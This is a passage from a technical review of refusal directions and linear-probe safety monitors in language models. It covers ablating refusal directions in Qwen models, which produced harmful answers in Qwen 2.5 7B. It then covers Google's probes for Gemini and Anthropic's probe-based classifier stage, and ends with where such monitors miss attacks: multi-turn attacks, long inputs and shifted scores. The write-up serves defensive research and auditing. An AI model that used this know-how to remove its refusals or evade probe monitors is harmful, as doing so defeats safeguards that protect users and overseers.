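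Removing five directions had little effect in the 14B model. This could mean that refusal needs more than five directions, that the method found the wrong ones, or that refusal is not linear in this model, so the results do not show that refusal has more dimensions there. The edit also removed only the first direction completely and the others in part. General knowledge scores fell in the 14B model as well, which Winninger could not explain.

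Size is also a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Removing the difference in means led to harmful answers on 65% of requests in Qwen 2.5 7B and 7% in Qwen 3 8B, though the two models are nearly the same size. Qwen 2.5 7B does not write out its reasoning, and it was trained differently. Removing one direction was also highly effective in much larger chat models, including Qwen2.5-72B. If the number of dimensions depended mainly on size, removing one direction should have worked least well in those models.

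Differences in training, rather than size, could also explain why refusal has more dimensions in some models than in others. Labunets raised the stable rank of refusal in a one-billion-parameter model by varying the openings of the refusals it was trained on. Newer models may have had more varied refusal training. The claim that dimension grows with size therefore rests on trends within two Qwen families up to 14 billion parameters, and applying it to much larger models is extrapolation. Testing it properly would require giving models of several sizes the same refusal training.

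### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested cyberattack probes on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes are meant for monitoring, which requires reading a concept but not editing it. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and the researchers estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify each request.

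False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. A probe that catches 97% of attacks but flags 0.7% of harmless requests would flag 97 attacks and about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 73 would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when setting thresholds. The table shows some of their results as percentages. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

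| Detector | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest window average | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.38 |
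| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.04 |

An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then learns how much weight to give each token. Being nonlinear was not enough on its own, since the probe still missed almost as many long attacks as the averaged linear probe. Applying it to short windows of text and taking the highest result solved most of the problem. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as many resources.

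The attention probes also combine tokens differently, so the comparison does not show whether Gemini represents harm linearly. Testing a linear probe with learned token weights and the same windows would help.

The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Combining a probe with a language model worked better than either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking of the best systems is uncertain.

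### Anthropic's linear first stage

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to screen requests and replies. They raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that screens every exchange with a linear probe. The probe's score at each token is

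score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L + b

where x₁ to x_L are the activations at all L layers. A running average smooths the scores, so that one odd token cannot trigger the probe. If the average passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

The probe's performance depended on its training method as well as its linear form. Most of a harmful reply may consist of harmless sentences, so training the probe to label every token of such a reply "harmful" would teach the probe to flag harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. Both this weighting and the smoothing reduced missed attacks.

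On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to defeat the safeguards, the linear probe nearly matched the separate Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different errors, so combining them caught more than either did alone. Running the probe takes very little compute. A similar probe on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

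In a month of tests on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An earlier two-stage version without the probe flagged 0.036% but needed about eight times as much computation, so the probe mainly saved computation. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier version. At the earlier rate they would have found one or two, so the difference is too small to establish that the new system is more robust.

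A linear probe was thus good enough for a first stage alongside a stronger classifier. This does not show that harmfulness has one direction, because the probe uses a different direction in each layer and performed worse with fewer layers. The result is also weak evidence about very long inputs, since the comparison of probes cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

### What would go wrong if linearity failed

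A second classifier examines only the exchanges that the linear probe passes on, so it cannot catch any kind of harm that the probe misses altogether. If the probe passes on 90% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall. A better second classifier could raise this to at most 90%. The overall rate also wouldn't show whether the 10% missed by the probe all belonged to one kind of attack.

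A fixed threshold's error rates can change substantially when scores shift, even if their ranking stays the same. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that escalates 5.5% of them lies about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean. A model update that raised every harmless score by half a standard deviation would increase escalations to nearly 14%. If harmful scores were also normally distributed, with a mean two standard deviations above the threshold, lowering them all by half a standard deviation would raise misses from 2.3% to 6.7%. Scores could shift this way with a purely linear representation too, but a curved one would make it harder to find a single new threshold that works for every kind of prompt.

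If subtracting the same amount of a refusal direction affects requests differently, a developer who does this to reduce over-refusal will find that the model still refuses some harmless requests and no longer refuses some harmful ones. In a reasoning model, the edit can also change what the model writes before it replies, and each changed sentence affects what follows. Testing only the final answers to a standard set of prompts could miss both effects.

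An audit could also give false assurance. Qwen 3 14B still refuses most harmful requests after the difference in means is removed, but this shows only that its refusals survive one particular edit, not that they are robust. A probe applied to GPT-OSS-20B at the end of the prompt may detect a clear refusal signal before the model has written the reasoning that reverses it. An audit of such a model would have to cover the reasoning as well as the prompt, and compare the probe's readings with the model's final response.
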